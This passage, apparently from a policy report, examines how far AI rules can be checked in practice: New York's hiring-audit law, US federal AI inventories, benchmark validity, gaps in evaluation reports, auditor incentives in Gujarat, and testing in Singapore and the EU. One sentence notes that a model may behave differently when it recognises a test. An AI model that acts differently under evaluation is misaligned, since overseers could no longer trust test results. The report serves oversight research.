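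All 32 companies that DCWP reviewed came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could not show how many others used a covered tool and published nothing.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first point is weak because most complaints do not reach DCWP and it looks only at employers with published audits, so it would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. The second point is more persuasive, since an investigator would need to learn how each employer weighs a tool's output.

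Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller found that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the city can fix much of the problem without a new law.

### What has changed in New York since

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had found.

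The department has had a new commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. In a speech reported by The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against AI companies.

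All this should make a fine more likely, and by the supermarket's calculation the likelihood of a fine matters more than its size. But Levine's early work has also covered pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, so hiring audits are only one of the demands on the new staff.

### US federal agencies and the April deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21, or stop using the systems. Outsiders can check compliance more easily than with the New York law because agencies must publish inventories of their AI. Government Executive (2026) reports that the consolidated inventory for 2025 lists 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

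For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared the replies with the inventories.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Reported compliance for its one use, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
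| State | Retired one use; listed no appeal process for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from one use; had not met all requirements for another |
| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Had ended no uses; its inventory gives no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
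| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory and gave no reply |

The duty had some effect. Veterans Affairs pulled back four systems, and Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. The same cannot be said of most employers in New York, where a bad result has no prescribed consequence.

NASA's spokesperson and its inventory disagreed, which shows the risk of relying on an agency's word. A completed inventory doesn't prove that the tests behind it were sound either. Veterans Affairs filled in nine fields for each of 90 systems, including tools that help doctors read colonoscopies and breast scans, but those entries don't establish the quality of the testing. Outsiders may also be unable to see the assessments themselves. Labor keeps its impact assessment forms in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop.

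The agencies that gave no update include some with the most sensitive uses of AI. One is the Department of Homeland Security, whose Mobile Fortify app lets officers identify people by matching a photograph against a database. The department was in a partial shutdown at the time, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research group, said this was no excuse because everyone had known the deadline was coming. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, noted that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the previous administration.

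### Complying by changing the label

An agency can meet the deadline by reclassifying a system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency with a system for managing records. Both decisions may well be right. An office assistant that drafts emails probably should not face the same checks as a tool that reads breast scans. Still, agencies should explain why they reclassify a system around the time the duty takes effect.

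*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent edition of the government's data, counts 110 systems that belong to a category presumed high-impact but that agencies have declared not high-impact. That is about one for every four of the 445 systems labelled high-impact. Counting only the labelled systems would miss these 110, the cases in which an agency's judgement made the most difference.

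In August 2026, the government's personnel office narrowed the category further by advising that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). A federal agency could therefore use a CV ranker to support its recruiters without following the minimum practices, while a private employer in Manhattan might need an annual audit for the same software.

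An independent check can catch doubtful classifications. The Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact AI uses, but in September its inspector general concluded that the agency needed to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). This makes the agency's report less reliable, though it doesn't prove that the agency had a high-impact system.

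Agencies have rarely used waivers, which are a more open way to avoid the requirements than relabelling a tool as not high-impact. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in its inventory. It waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Relabelling is easier because agencies have to reconfirm waivers every year. If relabelling became harder, waivers would probably become more common.

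### Complete inventories and useful ones

The inventories have had quality problems for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two agencies had listed systems that they later decided were not AI.

In February 2026, GAO checked the Department of Homeland Security's January AI inventory and found that it contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries contain little about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools perform. GAO checked whether the fields were complete, and a complete inventory can omit how often a tool such as Mobile Fortify wrongly identifies people.

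### Canada and the model developers

Canadian federal departments publish their algorithmic impact assessments on a single government portal, so researchers don't have to search hundreds of websites as they do in New York. But the portal lists only the assessments that departments have made. To find missing ones, researchers can compare it with the public register of AI systems in federal institutions, which the government launched in November 2025. Any registered system that is covered by the directive but has no assessment on the portal would need explaining.

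Checking timing requires a similar comparison. A Canadian department must complete its assessment before it starts using a system. A department that published its assessment after the launch published late, but it may still have completed the assessment on time. To find out, a researcher would need the date an official signed the assessment and a record of when the department first used the system on an applicant.

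The largest AI developers are few and well known, which makes a missing document much easier to spot. On the day of a release, anyone can look for the framework and risk summary that California's SB 53 requires. But a developer whose model was near the law's computation threshold could publish nothing and argue that the model fell below it, and outsiders could seldom check. This would again be null compliance, though for a handful of companies instead of hundreds.

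The published summaries are unreliable evidence of what developers did. In the hacking example, a summary that reports a score of 41 looks complete even if the developer also recorded a 48. Employees and, from 2028, the Illinois auditors are better placed to discover such an omission.

If a report required under the EU's Code of Practice is not online, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer failed to write it or sent it only to the AI Office, so measuring compliance in the EU is largely up to that office. Enforcement in California and the EU began only in 2026, so both have a much shorter record than New York's law.

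### What to count

These designs leave different things for an outsider to count.

| Duty | Is a document missing? | Is it any good? | Did the organisation act as it describes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Hard to tell, because employers decide whether the law covers them | Partly visible in the published figures | Only DCWP can ask |
| M-25-21 | Visible for systems in the inventory, if the label is right | Mostly hidden; the inventory has short answers | Inspectors general and GAO can check |
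| Canada's directive | Visible by comparing the portal with the register, if the register is complete | Visible in the published answers | Needs the department's own records |
| SB 53 | Usually visible | Visible only in summary | Employees can report it |
| Code of Practice | Visible to the AI Office | Visible to the AI Office | The AI Office can investigate |

A case can score high in one column and low in the next. Veterans Affairs had an entry for every deployed high-impact system, but nobody outside the department can judge most of the tests. In New York, few employers published anything, but the published audits contained enough figures for Gerchick and colleagues to find their faults. A law that required only a statement that an audit had taken place would probably have had a higher compliance rate and given the city less information.

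Even a perfect record in every column would not show that fewer people suffer discrimination. That would require comparing outcomes for applicants before and after an employer audited its tool, or at similar employers with and without an audit. Neither New York study could make such a comparison, because the employers' audits do not record how recruiters treated applicants before the law took effect, and most employers published no figures.

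## What experiments and trials show about the tests

A city that receives a complete test report from its software company still has to decide how much to trust it. The company might get a different result if it repeated the test, and an auditor who wants to keep the company as a client may have described the result too favorably. Experiments can help resolve these doubts in a way that counting published documents cannot, because a researcher can change one part of a test and see whether the result changes.

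### One model, eight setups

Yorke's eight setups of GPT-4o differed in ways that two government departments might reasonably choose. For instance, one gave the model worked examples, while another asked it to reason step by step before choosing a topic. Accuracy against the human coders ranged from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent across the eight setups, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A regulator who looked only at accuracy would treat the setups as interchangeable.

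The setups often disagreed about individual questions, with at least two choosing different topics for 24.3 per cent of them. In March 2006, for example, an MP asked the prime minister to support women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five of the setups filed this under law and crime, and the other three setups filed it under social welfare. Either label is defensible, but the choice determines which topic's total includes the question.

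For a benefits scorer, the same pattern would affect people's income. Suppose two versions of the scorer each give a wrongly low score to 30 of 1,000 eligible applicants. Both have a 3 per cent error rate, so the company would declare the same accuracy for either. If the two groups of 30 do not overlap, the choice of version decides which group gets the wrongly low scores.

Some of the variation is chance. Yorke ran one setup five times without changing anything, and pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78 per cent of labels. The other setups disagreed with that one on 5.0 to 11.6 per cent of labels, so the choice of setup seems to matter more than chance. The comparison is rough, because the repeats were run about five months after the main experiment and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

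The overall results varied less. The same five topics were the most common under all eight setups, although the top two swapped places under three of them. Any of the setups would have given a general idea of what MPs ask about.

### Three accuracy figures from the same labels

Dropping disputed questions raises the accuracy of Yorke's main setup without changing a label, and counting only the answers with a high confidence score raises it further.

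| Answers counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of them | 69.6% |
| Only questions on which all eight setups agreed | 79.0% |
| Only answers with a confidence score of at least 0.99 | 83.6% |

The second figure leaves out about a quarter of the questions, including half of those on public lands. The model did badly on public lands questions, where 440 of its 480 labels across the eight setups differed from the human coding. Agreement between the setups is also weak evidence that they are right, because they all use the same model. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders had chosen another.

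The third figure comes from a hypothetical rule that sends every answer with a score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. Under the main setup, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of answers. The figures imply that the model was right on only about 45 per cent of those, so the rule did pick out answers that needed checking. But when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, the same rule flagged only 0.9 per cent of answers, and accuracy on the rest was 68.7 per cent, almost the same as accuracy on all answers. Across the eight setups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent.

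In a city that gets 400 applications a week, that is the difference between checking about 4 files and 164 under the same policy wording. Part of the gap may come from how Yorke extracted the score, since a model that reasons first may produce the score before it has reached an answer. But a software company could easily extract the score the same way, and no one could tell this from a promise that people will review uncertain cases.

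### What official documents ask for

Yorke then read 37 official documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from EU bodies, to see whether following them would reveal such problems. Both sets call for organisations to test AI before use, monitor it and have people review it where the stakes are high. They mostly let the assessor choose the measure and the pass mark, as the AI Act does when it lets providers set their own metrics and thresholds.

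A UK testing framework for the public sector gives an illustrative pass mark of more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs being acceptable to reviewers. If agreement with the human coders counted as acceptable, Yorke's main setup would fail at 69.6 or 79.0 per cent and pass at 83.6. The highest figure excludes some answers. It would be fair to report if people actually checked those answers, but readers would need to know about the exclusion.

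The documents cover repeated runs better. A guide by six national audit offices, including the UK's, recommends running the same prompt several times, and the AI Act requires consistent performance, but neither specifies how much disagreement is too much. None of the passages that Yorke cites addresses the effect of dropping disputed cases, and the UK documents seldom specify what should happen after a failed check.

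Yorke proposes that organisations keep a short record of the cases they excluded, the results of repeated runs and the rule for human review. Nobody has yet tested whether such a record would improve decisions.

The study is small, covering one task and one model. Newer models have since overtaken that model and may give steadier answers. Yorke began with 17 setups but lost data from nine when a cloud provider's storage was deleted. Yorke also did not observe any human reviewers, and coded the documents with AI assistance and no second coder. The documents show only what officials ask for. Still, one example is enough to show that an accuracy figure can leave out a great deal, and in the wider counts, governance texts likewise name tests far more often than pass marks.

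### Benchmarks as legal evidence

Developers of general-purpose models often rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation by state-of-the-art methods, so the quality of the evidence depends on how good those methods are.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions are common in safety research, where terms such as "harmlessness" have no agreed meaning. Fewer than one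 in ten benchmarks used complete real-life tasks.

A benchmark can also mislead when its questions differ from those a model will get in use. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers.

Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The earlier hacking example shows why an authority should ask for them. The model completed 48 of 100 tasks, and the developer had set its limit at 50 with a margin of 5. If the tasks are a random sample of those an attacker might attempt, the 95 per cent range for the model's true success rate is approximately

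*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.48 and *n* = 100, the range runs from 38 to 58 per cent. A margin of 5 is therefore too small to allow for chance in the developer's choice of tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the range would narrow to between 45 and 51 per cent.

An authority could also compare benchmarks with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and that this pattern should distinguish them from tests of other abilities. If one hacking benchmark ranked a model first and another ranked it last, at least one would probably be measuring something other than hacking ability. Bean and colleagues found that 35.2 per cent of papers compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject.

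A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Because of these weaknesses, a high score on a test of a dangerous ability is stronger evidence that a model has the ability than a low score is that it lacks it. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital's network has shown that it can do so, unless it saw the solution in training. Failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that it didn't give its answers in the required format, which about a fifth of the benchmarks specify. An authority that receives a low score therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

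The review covers academic benchmarks, not developers' private tests for dangerous abilities, which may be better or worse. Classifying the papers also required judgement, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately well. This could change the percentages, but it is unlikely to change the finding that weaknesses are common.

### What evaluation reports leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models to check whether they give readers the information needed to interpret a score. Developers, government institutes and independent testers published the reports between 2023 and early 2025.

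| Information | Reports that give it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| The access and resources the evaluators had | 7 |
| Peer review or another quality check before publication | 4 |
| How the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts | 3 |
| When the results will be out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports in the fourth row mostly described the contracts of people hired to provide a human comparison, and contained little information about the evaluators.

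The missing details can change what a score means. An official who reads that a model completed 41 hacking tasks, but not what resources the testers had, cannot tell whether 41 is close to the model's limit. If the developer improves the model a month later, the score may no longer apply, but without an expiry condition in the report, the official has no reason to ask for a new report.

The rules did little to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, standards and company policies and found that 8 required or recommended disclosing how evaluators were chosen, paid or kept independent. Only 2, including the EU's rules, covered evaluators' access and resources.

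The scores measure how fully each report describes its evaluation, so a report could score well while describing a poor test. The reports also predate the main duties on model developers in the EU and California. California's disclosure duty addresses some of the omissions, but it does not require developers to publish how much time or access outside evaluators had.

### A trial with auditors in Gujarat

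A report can be complete and still be false. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from a two-year randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

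The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers repeat 20% of readings without warning |
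| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The researchers also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements made under the old system, to check how honest the auditors had been. Auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

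Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. The same firms therefore behaved differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement did not come only from attracting honest auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess was under one and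 a half times the limit.

### How far the trial carries over to AI

Notified bodies in the EU, bias auditors in New York and the future auditors of AI developers in Illinois have the same conflict of interest, because their clients choose and pay them. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but the Gujarat audits show that auditors can favour a client despite formal safeguards, because they want to be hired again.

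*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, cites the trial as showing that auditors were more accurate when the audited firm did not pay them, and recommends that firms should ideally neither choose nor pay their auditors. The trial supports this recommendation less directly than the paper suggests, because the researchers introduced all the changes together and cannot separate the effect of who paid from that of the surprise checks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus also had a separate effect. A law that copied only the central fund might therefore achieve much less than the trial did.

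Surprise checks would suit some AI audits. A second auditor with the same hiring records should get the same impact ratio, and would quickly notice impossible ratios like those in New York's published audits. General-purpose models are harder to check, because two honest evaluators using different tools could give the same model scores of 41 and 48. The authority would first have to prescribe the method, as Gujarat does for measuring smoke.

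Honest reports also need to have consequences. Gujarat's worst polluters had reason to fear closure, but New York's audit law imposes nothing comparable for a bad result.

Random assignment would be awkward for the few companies that build the most capable models, since an auditor needs time to understand each one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that auditors appointed by a public body would have fewer conflicts of interest, but warns of delays and less access to evidence than the public body itself would have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends lighter measures, including a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company and a waiting period before staff move between the auditor and the company. These would remove some conflicts, but a developer could still pick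 an auditor known to be lenient.

Plants in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the samples. An AI regulator could look for the same warning sign without a new system, by checking whether bias audits are priced below the cost of collecting and checking the data.

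### Singapore's paired tests

Singapore has tried to build a market for outside testing without requiring anyone to use it. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised the Global AI Assurance Pilot. Between March and May 2025, 17 organisations that use generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications tested had to be in use or about to go into use, and the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used them. The planned trial of the EU's impact assessment template lacks this outside view.

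AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. They mostly wrote new test questions for each application, because nobody had suitable data ready. This fits the findings of Bean and colleagues, since a general benchmark may reveal little about whether a hospital's chatbot gives the right dose. But if two hospitals use different questions, their test results may not be comparable.

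The answers were most often judged by human reviewers or by a second language model used as a judge. The AI Verify Foundation considers model judges necessary because people cannot read enough answers, but it wants humans to check the models' judgements against their own. Yorke's 191 unanimous disagreements with the human coders are a good reason for such checks, since a judge built on the same model as the application might share its mistakes.

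The pilot's aim was to record how firms test. Its participants volunteered and it had no comparison group, so it does not show whether outside testing makes applications safer.

A permanent programme followed in July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The applications include an AI agent for hiring, a hospital chatbot that advises junior doctors on treatment and doses, and a chatbot that gives children early emotional support. In October, IMDA also published a starter kit for testing AI agents. The kit covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026).

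Singapore now accredits testing firms as well. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors examine a firm's technical skill, track record, finances and capacity, and accreditation lasts 12 months. Accreditation does not guarantee that a system the firm has tested is safe, and a test result does not cover later changes to the system. The foundation has accredited its first group of firms.

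Accreditation should help a hospital avoid an incompetent tester. It does less to stop a competent tester from trying to please its client, because the hospital still chooses the firm and the published criteria do not mention surprise repeats of the firm's tests. Gujarat's auditors were also certified. In Singapore, testers may be less tempted to please the client for now, since a hospital that volunteers for a test probably wants to know the result. That would change if a law required the test before a hospital could use the chatbot.

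## What assessors, providers and deployers report

Published test reports often leave out constraints on the work, such as evaluators having only a week or a supplier refusing to hand over its data. Researchers have to ask the people who do the work about these constraints. Many of these people sell software, audits or advice, so their answers may suit their business. For example, a company that says it takes discrimination seriously may simply be advertising. Admissions are usually better evidence, because a company has little to gain by falsely saying that it measured bias and then changed nothing.

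### Providers and deployers in five EU countries

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked people who build and use AI in sensitive areas how they judge its effects on rights. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on 38 interviews about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Interviewers spoke to 11 providers, 10 deployers, 5 organisations that were both, and 12 experts between summer 2024 and early 2025.

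None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. One provider held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its test data. A deployer in asylum work called it an "unspoken premise" that its system did not harm the rights to asylum, a fair trial and equal treatment.

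The AI Act's assessment duties had not begun and the AI Office had not yet drafted its template, so these organisations were not necessarily breaking the law. The interviews are more useful as a record of where organisations started. More of them knew about discrimination than in a similar FRA study in 2020, but they knew much less about the rights most closely tied to their own work.

| Area | Interviews | A right that no interviewee raised as being at risk |
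|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Liberty, for example when a system contributes to a decision to detain someone |
| Education | 6 | Education |
| Employment | 7 | Choosing an occupation and engaging in work |
| Law enforcement | 6 | The presumption of innocence and the right to a defence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Social security and social assistance |

Vocabulary may explain part of this gap. A company could test carefully for wrongful refusals without knowing the name of the right to social assistance, and one public benefits provider did mention that people could lose income, the main harm that right protects against. But most of the benefits interviewees talked about bias and privacy, and a scoring system can treat every group equally, keep its data secure and still refuse eligible people.

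Interviewees also disagreed about which systems were high-risk, sometimes when discussing the same system. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because its safeguards had already removed the risks. The AI Act uses neither test. These may be honest mistakes, but providers also have an incentive to class their systems as low-risk, because doing so avoids most of the Act's duties.

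### Safeguards that few had tested

Many interviewees told FRA that they reduced risks by having a person check the output. It was mostly unclear why they had chosen their safeguards or whether anyone had tested them. An interviewee who worked on a tool for social insurance claims conceded that an official might just press the button and accept the AI's suggestion.

One employer measured its system's bias by sex and age. The results raised awareness in the organisation but led to no new process or policy. This is a single case, but the employer had no reason to invent it, and it shows that an organisation can measure bias without acting on the results.

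Reassuring answers are harder to assess. The deployer of a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour said two audits had found no bias, but an outside expert said the system seemed to give Roma prisoners higher risk scores. FRA promised interviewees anonymity, without which they might not have taken part. It does not identify the system, so readers cannot look up the audits and decide who was right.

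Several providers and deployers asked for templates, training and advice on measuring bias. One deployer using AI in employment had learned to pick a measure that non-technical colleagues could understand, but warned that "with 10 different other metrics you can tell 10 different stories". FRA cites a Dutch pilot in which some government organisations lacked the expertise to complete a rights assessment. This gives the requests some support, though asking for guidance can also be an excuse for having done little.

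Some interviewees welcomed the AI Act because it would force careless competitors to improve. That is plausible, but a company that already tests carefully also gains when its rivals have to pay for careful testing too. FRA also has an interest, since it helps the AI Office with the template and wants more money for the bodies that protect rights.

The sample is too small to give percentages for all of Europe, and FRA had trouble finding people willing to talk. Organisations with the weakest practices may have been the least willing, in which case practices were worse overall than FRA found.

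### What each side of a sale cannot see

The company that sells the benefits scorer knows how it built and tested the system. The city knows how long its caseworkers spend on each file and how many refused applicants win on appeal. Each needs some of the other's information to do its own assessment.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to tell the deployer about the system's accuracy, its performance for particular groups and any foreseeable misuse that could threaten rights. The city could use this to ask for the error rate among speakers of minority languages, but the answer would still be based on the provider's test of 100 people, which was too small. FRA recommends that deployers, as part of their rights assessment, check whether they have received all the relevant information from the provider.

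Deployers also need to tell providers about problems they find. In one of FRA's education cases, a deployer realised that software for assessing reading might underrate children who spoke another language at home, because they did not know certain words or references. The deployer asked the provider to adjust the texts and let schools record which children were learning the language. The provider might not have discovered the problem by itself.

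In asylum work, developers and authorities sometimes lacked the information they needed to check their AI systems. One provider's developers could not check whether their system flagged people with certain characteristics more often, because they had no access to the data it processed in use. One asylum authority used AI to find security-related statements in interviews and passed these to the security services. It received no feedback, so it could not learn how many of the alerts were wrong.

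Providers that want to test for bias may lack the data. CVs often leave out ethnicity, so one recruitment provider used nationality instead, which it admitted was a poor substitute. An applicant from an ethnic minority who has the same nationality as the majority would be counted in the majority group.

Customers could demand better information, but one provider told FRA that it had not written internal guidelines because its customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights. Some deployers may also prefer not to know how well a system works, because a city that learns of a high error rate has to fix it, explain it or knowingly ignore it.

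The people affected have the least information. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public about AI in schools, recruitment and policing. One person, asked about software that helps Spanish police spot false complaints, had not known the system existed and wondered "how am I going to know how to complain?" about it. In the education interviews, a deployer described a letter telling parents that the AI's analyses were "completely objective". Parents who believed it would have little reason to report a mistake.

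### Auditors under New York's law

New York City's Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the annual bias audit, but the software vendor often holds the data. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about how this worked between July 2023 and January 2024, the law's first months.

One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial" party and had to be aggressive to get the data. Others said non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers made access difficult. Vendors may have had good reasons to protect job applicants' data or their own designs, and the auditors' accounts give only one side. But the law did not require vendors to cooperate, so refusing had few consequences for them unless they risked losing the customer.

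Employers could be reluctant too. One auditor compared clients' reactions to bad results with the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong data. Some clients collected no data on ethnicity or sex and concluded that their tools could not be biased. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, as in the national population. Auditors also reported that some audits used ethnicity or sex guessed from applicants' names, although the city's rules forbid this.

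Auditors who did get the data still had a lot of freedom in choosing which of it to use. One told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's records that gave "stellar results", because the city offered almost no guidance on sampling. The auditor denied doing so. The warning is more convincing than the denial because it describes a weakness in the auditor's own product.

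Because the law's scope was vague, clients asked whether they needed an audit at all, and auditors had to help them decide whether their software "substantially assisted" a decision. Auditors have a business interest in the answer, since saying yes gains them a customer and saying no may keep a customer for other services.

Two interviewees said that those other services, such as preparing companies for audits and advising them on AI, were more lucrative than a bias audit, which a client buys once a year at most. Many auditors worked for companies they already knew. An auditor hoping to sell further advice has a reason not to upset the client, although one that sells repairs also has a reason to find faults. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. One interviewee defended close contact with clients, saying that it improved their data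 and therefore the audit. Close contact can help in this way, but the trial in Gujarat suggests that the financial pressure on auditors is serious.

In some early cases, the employer asked another of its own departments to do the audit and called it independent. Groves and colleagues recommend clearer rules on who counts as an auditor, duties for vendors and a public collection of audits. They disclose that some of them had commented on the city's draft rules alongside other civil society groups, which mostly wanted a broader law. Their account of the data problems comes from auditors, many of whom had commercial reasons to support the law.

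Moving the duty to vendors would help with data access, but a vendor's audit might miss differences in how employers use the same software. The vendor would have to share its data and the employer would have to report how it uses the results.

### What auditors wanted before the law

An earlier survey, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), found the same frustrations among auditors in several industries. It covered 152 people involved in AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit, and was accompanied by interviews with leaders in the field. Of the respondents, 95 per cent wanted the law to require audits, but only 42 per cent wanted this for every AI system. The other supporters would have limited the requirement to high-stakes uses.

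Auditors unsurprisingly supported compulsory audits, since they would profit from them, but most respondents had never done an audit, and not all of them would have benefited. A bigger problem is that the researchers looked for people already engaged with audits, who probably think audits are worthwhile. This makes the survey a poor guide to what AI companies or the public wanted.

It is a better guide to what happened during audits. The researchers asked 43 auditors which of their needs went unmet.

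| Unmet need | Auditors, out of 43 |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time | 28 |
| Power to require changes before release | 23 |
| Reports of harm after release | 18 |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 17 |
| Permission to publish | 16 |
| The system's technical inputs | 15 |

Four in five auditors had recommended changes that the client did not make. Some of that advice may have been bad or too expensive, but a duty to have an audit would not by itself have made clients follow the good advice.

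Several interviewees thought legal fears kept companies from commissioning audits. An internal auditor at a social media company described the attitude as "if we do, we're going to find a problem". The firm in Coglianese and Lazer's example has a similar attitude and avoids a study because the findings could force it to spend money.

More than half of the auditors hired by a company lacked access to data or technical details, as did half of the fully independent ones. No auditor employed inside a company had this problem. Independent auditors were generally free to publish, but those employed or hired by the company often were not. Most respondents (82 per cent) wanted the law to require publication in some form. Yet when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only 4 linked to any results, and several cited confidentiality agreements. The researchers could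 therefore check few of the auditors' claims about their methods.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites an interview study of 35 auditors and reports that the field still lacks dependable tools, common standards and safeguards such as rotating audit firms.

### A week with a new model

Outside evaluators of general-purpose models are short of time as well as information. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws on a review of published evaluation reports and conversations with experts. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week for two Anthropic models released in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

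A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but evaluators usually need longer to design new tests or repair ones that fail. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 1 of every 100 attempts. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 5 per cent after 300. If each attempt involves hours of simulated hacking, an evaluator with one week may have to stop long before reaching 300.

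The kind of access matters too. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main risk to the developer |
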